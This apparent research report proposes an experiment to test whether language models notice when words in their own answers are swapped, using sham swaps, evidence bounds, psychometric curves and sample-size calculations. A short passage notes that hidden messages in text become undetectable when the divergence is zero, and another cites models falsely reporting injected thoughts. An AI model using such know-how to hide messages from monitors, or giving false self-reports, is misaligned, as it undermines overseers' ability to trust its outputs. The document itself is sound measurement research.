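| Wrong style | Speech (timing, voice) | Inflates | Imitate the model's ordinary answers |
| Alerted subject | Speech | Inflates | Test several wordings, with and without a warning |
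| Yes-bias or caution | Speech | Either | Include unaltered trials and ask "which" |
| Task demands | Speech | Hides | Stop altering before asking; allow reasoning |
| Selective exclusion | Speech | Either | Also report results for all trials |
| No other producer | Speech | Inflates | Alter another model's text in the same way |
| Objectionable content | New | Inflates | Insert answers the model sometimes gives |
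| Artificial errors | New | Inflates | Use errors from the model's own runs |
| Hidden tags | New | Usually inflates | Read raw requests; reload all text in the same way |
| Broken tokens | New | Inflates | Cut text at token boundaries |
| Credit for success | New | Either | Compare transcripts with the same outcome |
| Learned answers | New | Either | Reword the question; alter internal states |
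| Biased judges | New | Either | Hide the condition; check against human labels |
| Different question sets | New | Distorts comparisons | Use questions common to all models |

Alerting a model to possible tampering inflates estimates of how often it detects tampering unprompted. This isn't a problem if researchers want to know how well the model can detect tampering when it looks for it, because they have to tell it to look.

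### Running the model again

Some of the problems in speech experiments disappear with a model because researchers can run it repeatedly from the same state. The Lund researchers excluded trials after a first detection, but this isn't necessary with a model because each alteration can go to a fresh copy that has never encountered one. Practice and tiredness don't carry over between trials either.

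Researchers can also measure the effect of asking about an alteration by questioning one copy of a model, letting another continue without a question, and comparing the two. A human speaker can't be tested both ways on the same utterance. Researchers can also control beliefs more easily in models, because they can randomly assign different explanations to copies of the same model. Franken and colleagues did not randomly assign explanations to their speakers.

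Fresh copies don't remove the other confounds. If the inserted text is in the wrong style, every copy gets the same clue, and if the model tends to answer "no", every copy shares that tendency. Repeated runs can also make the evidence look more extensive than it is. Cetoli ran thousands of trials on each model, all from the same 100 questions. More runs would measure the models' responses to those questions more precisely, but only new questions could show whether the results hold more widely.

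## A worked experiment with controls

No one seems to have combined live swaps, sham swaps and another model's text in a single experiment, so this section proposes one that does. A user asks the model to describe what it likes in a colour and then name one. When the model names its colour, a program replaces the word, and the model continues from the new word. Each answer contains at most one swap, and each trial uses a fresh copy of the model. The experimenters must first choose which words to insert, because the choice limits how well any model could do.

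### The evidence in one word

Suppose the model gives a word *x* the probability *p*(*x*), and the program inserts it with probability *q*(*x*). If *q*(*x*) is larger than *p*(*x*), the word is some evidence of a swap:

evidence = ln [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)]

The average over all the words the program inserts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) ln [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)]

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more swaps at a given false-alarm rate than one based on the ratio *q*/*p*. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) applies the lemma to telling human from machine text and shows that no test can beat guessing by more than √(KL/8). With a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, even the best possible detector would be right at most 60% of the time if half the answers contained a swap.

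Suppose the model gives "teal" a probability of 0.001 and the program inserts it with a probability of 0.05. The ratio of 50 amounts to 3.9 nats of evidence for a swap. If the program alters 1% of answers, the odds of a swap are 1 to 99 before anyone sees the word and 50 to 99 afterwards, a probability of about 34%. A perfect observer should still say the word is probably the model's own. If the program altered half of all answers, the same word would raise the probability to 98%. The experimenters should tell the model how often swaps occur, as G. and Lindsey did with their 50% chance of a prefill. Otherwise a "no" may reflect a reasonable belief that tampering is rare.

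Surprisal alone overstates the evidence for tampering. The surprisal of "teal" is 6.9 nats, but the evidence for a swap is only 3.9 nats, because "teal" is also fairly unlikely if there was a swap. The program inserts it only one time in 20.

The question should also identify the word that might have been replaced, as in "Did a program replace the colour in the answer above?" If the program might instead have replaced any one of 100 words, the overall ratio is the average of the ratios for all 100. One word with a ratio of 50 among 99 others that average 1 gives an overall ratio of only about 1.5.

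The words the model writes after the swap add no evidence, because the sampler draws them from the same probabilities whether it or the experimenter chose "teal". Further swaps would add evidence, since *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the best possible detector improves exponentially as samples accumulate. In the example with a 1% prior, a second swapped word with a ratio of 50 would raise the probability of tampering from 34% to 96%. But repeated swaps would bring back the problems of Cetoli's benchmark, where models also reacted to the damage from earlier swaps.

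### Swaps that leave no evidence

If *q* equals *p*, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. The experimenters can arrange this with a sham swap, in which the sampler draws a word and the program replaces it with a second word drawn from the same probabilities. Suppose the model gives "blue" 60%, "green" 30% and "purple" 10%. If the sampler draws "blue" and the program then draws "green", the program has replaced the model's word, but "green" had the same 30% chance of appearing as in an untouched answer.

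Steganography, or hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, relies on the same principle. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), a hidden message is perfectly secure when the divergence between texts with and without messages is zero.

With these three colours, the second draw gives the same word as the first 46% of the time. Discarding those trials because nothing changed would spoil the sham. Among the remaining trials, the program would insert "blue" 44% of the time, "green" 39% and "purple" 17%. Unlikely words would be too common, and a good observer could exploit the difference.

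A model should answer "yes" equally often to sham swaps and to unaltered answers. If it doesn't, something other than the text has revealed the swap, such as a hidden tag or cached states that the software failed to update.

Greedy decoding makes a sham swap impossible, because a second draw gives the same word again. Any other word must have come from a swap, so a model that had been told about the greedy decoding and could recover its own ranking of words could in principle detect every swap. Cetoli's benchmark has this problem. Settings that stop the sampler from drawing very unlikely words cause the same problem for those words. The proposed experiment therefore uses temperature 1 with no such cut-off.

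An outsider with the sampler's random seed could detect most sham swaps that changed the word. *DiFR* (2025) uses a shared seed to check whether a company is running a model as promised, because fixing the seed almost completely determines the next token. The model never receives the seed, so it can't make this check.

### Larger and smaller swaps

For real swaps, the experimenters can control the evidence exactly. They rank the possible words by probability and take the least likely ones until their probabilities add up to *m*. The program then draws a word from this group in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*m*. The ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) is therefore 1/*m* for every word in the group. "Teal" in the earlier example fits *m* = 0.02, since 0.001/0.02 = 0.05.

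| Share of probability (*m*) | Ratio | Evidence (nats) | Chance of a swap, if 1% of answers have one | Best possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (sham) | 1 | 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 | 2% | 75% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 9% | 95% |
| 2% | 50 | 3.91 | 34% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.91 | 91% | 99.95% |

The last column assumes an observer that answers "yes" to every word in the low-probability group. When that group's share is 10%, the observer detects every swap and wrongly flags 10% of unaltered answers, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 90%)/2 = 95%. Real vocabularies won't divide into exact shares, so the experimenters would use the nearest possible share and record it.

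Plotting the rate of "yes" answers against the evidence gives a psychometric curve like those for shifts in pitch. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) fitted such curves to models that take images. They showed the models patterns of visual noise at 160 levels of contrast and asked whether there was a pattern in the image. They took the contrast at which a model said "yes" half the time as its threshold. The results depended strongly on which of 25 wordings of the question they used.

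Their curve starts at zero, which leaves no room for false alarms. A more general form, which *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes as common in perception research, includes them:

P("yes") = γ + (1 − γ − κ) × *F*(*t*; α, β)

Here *t* is the size of the swap in nats of evidence, and *F* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. γ is the false-alarm rate, κ is the miss rate for the largest swaps, α sets the position of the curve, and β sets its steepness. With γ at 5% and κ at 20%, the rate of "yes" answers would rise from 5% to 80%. The experimenters could compare this curve with the best possible accuracy at each swap size to see how much of the available evidence the model uses.

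The rarest words will often look strange to any reader, so the size of the alteration alone can't separate self-monitoring from sensitivity to odd text. The experimenters should also measure how surprising each inserted word is to several other models. Some words will be unlikely for the tested model but ordinary for the others. Other insertions should keep the model's answer but express it in an unusual way. If the question asks for an invention and the model writes "car", the program could insert "automobile".

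### The conditions

The main experiment compares six conditions:

- **Unaltered text:** the model's own answer, which passes through the same software as the altered ones.
- **Sham swap:** a second draw from the model's own probabilities.
- **Real swaps:** words from the four smaller shares in the table.
- **Another model's text:** the same swaps in answers that a different model wrote, in the assistant's turn.
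- **User's turn:** the tested model's answers, with and without swaps, inside a user's message.
- **Edited plan:** an unaltered answer, after which the experimenters change the model's stored plan.

To compare the model's own text with another model's, the experimenters can choose questions on which both models picked "blue". The program then replaces that word with "teal" in both answers, so only the surrounding text differs. This comparison serves a similar purpose to the yoked echo in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*.

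To change the plan, the experimenters need two conversations that end with the same question but begin with messages that favour different colours. After the model has answered in one conversation, they replace its stored states for the words of the question with those from the other. The request stays the same, which avoids the main weakness of G. and Lindsey's replacement test. As a control, they should also use states from a third conversation that favours the original colour, to check whether any replacement makes the model say "yes". This condition needs access to the model's internal states, so outside researchers could run it only on open-weight models.

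### What to measure

The first measurement is the model's entropy immediately after the colour. For a baseline, the experimenters can return to the point just before the colour, let the sampler draw a colour normally many times, and average the entropy measured after each draw. This avoids the problem with Cetoli's whole-answer baseline.

The model then continues writing. Judges who don't know which answers contain swaps count how often it returns to its most likely colour and how often it comments on the word without being asked. The sham condition is the baseline here too, since a model may sometimes write "or maybe blue" after a colour it chose itself.

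A separate copy of the model stops after the sentence with the colour, before it can contradict the inserted word. It is then asked the question about replacement and must answer "yes" or "no".

The experimenters should also record the probability that the model gives to "yes", because the answer alone can leave out information. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal states of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. Qwen2.5-7B said "no change" on every trial with a usable answer, but its average stated confidence was 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 without one. Its confidence separated the two kinds of trial with a score of 0.65, where 0.5 means guessing.

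If the model answered "yes" to 30% of swaps and 5% of unaltered answers, its scores would be:

d′ = z(30%) − z(5%) ≈ −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12

balanced accuracy = (30% + 95%)/2 = 62.5%

The hit rate alone would be weak evidence that a model monitors itself, because a model can also report injected thoughts when there are none. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, some versions of Claude trained to refuse fewer requests often did this.

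The formula for d′ fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. A common remedy replaces 0% with 1/(2*N*) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. Ferrara trained one model to report alterations, and it answered all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials correctly, for a corrected d′ of 5.15. A perfect record over 1,000 trials of each kind would give 6.58, so at these extremes d′ depends partly on the number of trials.

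A perfect hit rate also hides differences between models. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to tell word pairs they had generated from pairs they had been given. Every model recognised all of its own pairs, so differences in d′ came only from false alarms. Using swaps of several sizes makes a perfect hit rate less likely, because at least some should be hard to detect.

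If an ordinary model fails the test, a copy trained to report swaps, like Ferrara's model, can also show whether the question and the scoring program work. The training should use different questions and inserted words from the test, so that the copy can't pass by memorising the answers.

Experimenters need to decide how to count unusable answers before the experiment begins. In one part of Ferrara's study, 14.4% of answers after an alteration were unusable, compared with 11.1% without one. The study's largest comparison gave a d′ of 0.004 when unusable answers were left out and −0.122 when they were counted as no evidence of a change, so the choice of rule mattered more than the effect being measured. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from an open-weight model avoids most of this problem.

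### How many trials

Suppose the experimenters want to tell a rate of 60% in one condition from 50% in another. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. The number of trials in each condition is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

Wang and colleagues calculated that 327 questions would give a 95% chance of distinguishing a rate of 60% from one of 50%. The proposed experiment needs more questions because it compares two measured rates, while theirs compared one measured rate with a fixed value.

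With 385 trials of each kind, the d′ of 1.12 in the example would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.87 to 1.37. This precision depends as much on the number of unaltered answers as on the number of altered ones. Lederman and Mahowald found no false alarms in 30 control trials with Qwen, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

The central comparison needs more trials. To test whether a model monitors its own text in particular, the experimenters have to compare the effect of a swap in its own text with the effect of a swap in another model's text. Each effect is a difference between the rates for altered and unaltered answers, so the comparison combines the noise of four rates. Detecting a 10-percentage-point gap between the two effects could take about 785 trials for each rate.

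The full design has 18 combinations of text and alteration: six for the model's own text, five for another model's text, five for the user's turn and two for the edited plan. With 785 trials each, these combinations produce about 14,000 short answers per model, compared with 10,100 in Cetoli's benchmark.

These figures apply when every trial uses a different question. The experimenters can instead use the same questions in every condition and compare the results question by question, which usually reduces the noise.

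A claim that a model can't detect a swap needs an equivalence test, not just a non-significant result. The test shows how large an effect the data can exclude. If the model answered "yes" to 5% of both unaltered and sham answers, 385 trials of each would exclude a difference of more than about 2.6 percentage points. The experimenters should test the sham condition first, because if the model responded differently to sham and unaltered answers, the other results would be unreliable.

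### What four hypotheses predict

The table shows how much the rate of "yes" answers should rise under each of four hypotheses. Swaps are compared with unaltered text from the same writer in the same position, and the edited plan is compared with the control replacement.

| Condition | No monitoring | General oddness | Fit with own distribution | Stored plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham swap | None | None | None | None |
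| Different answer, ordinary to other models | None | Little | Rises with surprisal | Rises |
| Same answer in unusual words, ordinary to other models | None | Little | Rises with surprisal | Little |
| Different answer, odd to any reader | None | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Same swaps in another model's text | None | Same as in own text | Smaller than in own text | Smaller than in own text |
| Same text in the user's turn | None | Same as in assistant's turn | Somewhat smaller | Small or none |
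| Plan edited after the answer | None | None | None | Rises |

If the general oddness hypothesis is right, the model looks for strange words regardless of who wrote them, so it should find "teal" equally strange in its own answer and in another model's. If it instead checks how well words fit its own distribution, another model's text will fit poorly even before the swap. The model will then raise more false alarms on that text, and a swap will increase the alarm rate by less.

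The second and third rows distinguish a check of wording from a check of meaning. A model that compares its answer with a plan should accept "automobile" in place of "car", while a model that relies on surprisal should flag the change. Editing the plan tests the same distinction in reverse, because the plan changes while the words and their original surprisal stay the same.

Entropy should rise after surprising words under all four hypotheses, so measuring it can't distinguish between them. But it can show whether a swap affected the model's predictions on trials where the model answered "no".

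### What the design cannot settle

A model could combine several of these checks, for example by detecting strange words regardless of who wrote them and also comparing important choices with a plan. The results would then fall between two columns, and the experimenters would have to estimate how much each check contributed.

Editing the plan separates the last two hypotheses only if the model registers surprisal as each word arrives. The model might instead recompute the fit when asked, using whatever states are in its cache, and then changing the plan would change the apparent fit too. The "automobile" test doesn't have this weakness, but a model might plan exact words as well as meanings.

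New questions and wordings would make it less likely that a model had only learned to imitate the right pattern of answers, but they couldn't rule it out.

Even a model that reached the best possible accuracy on every real swap would still be at chance on the shams.
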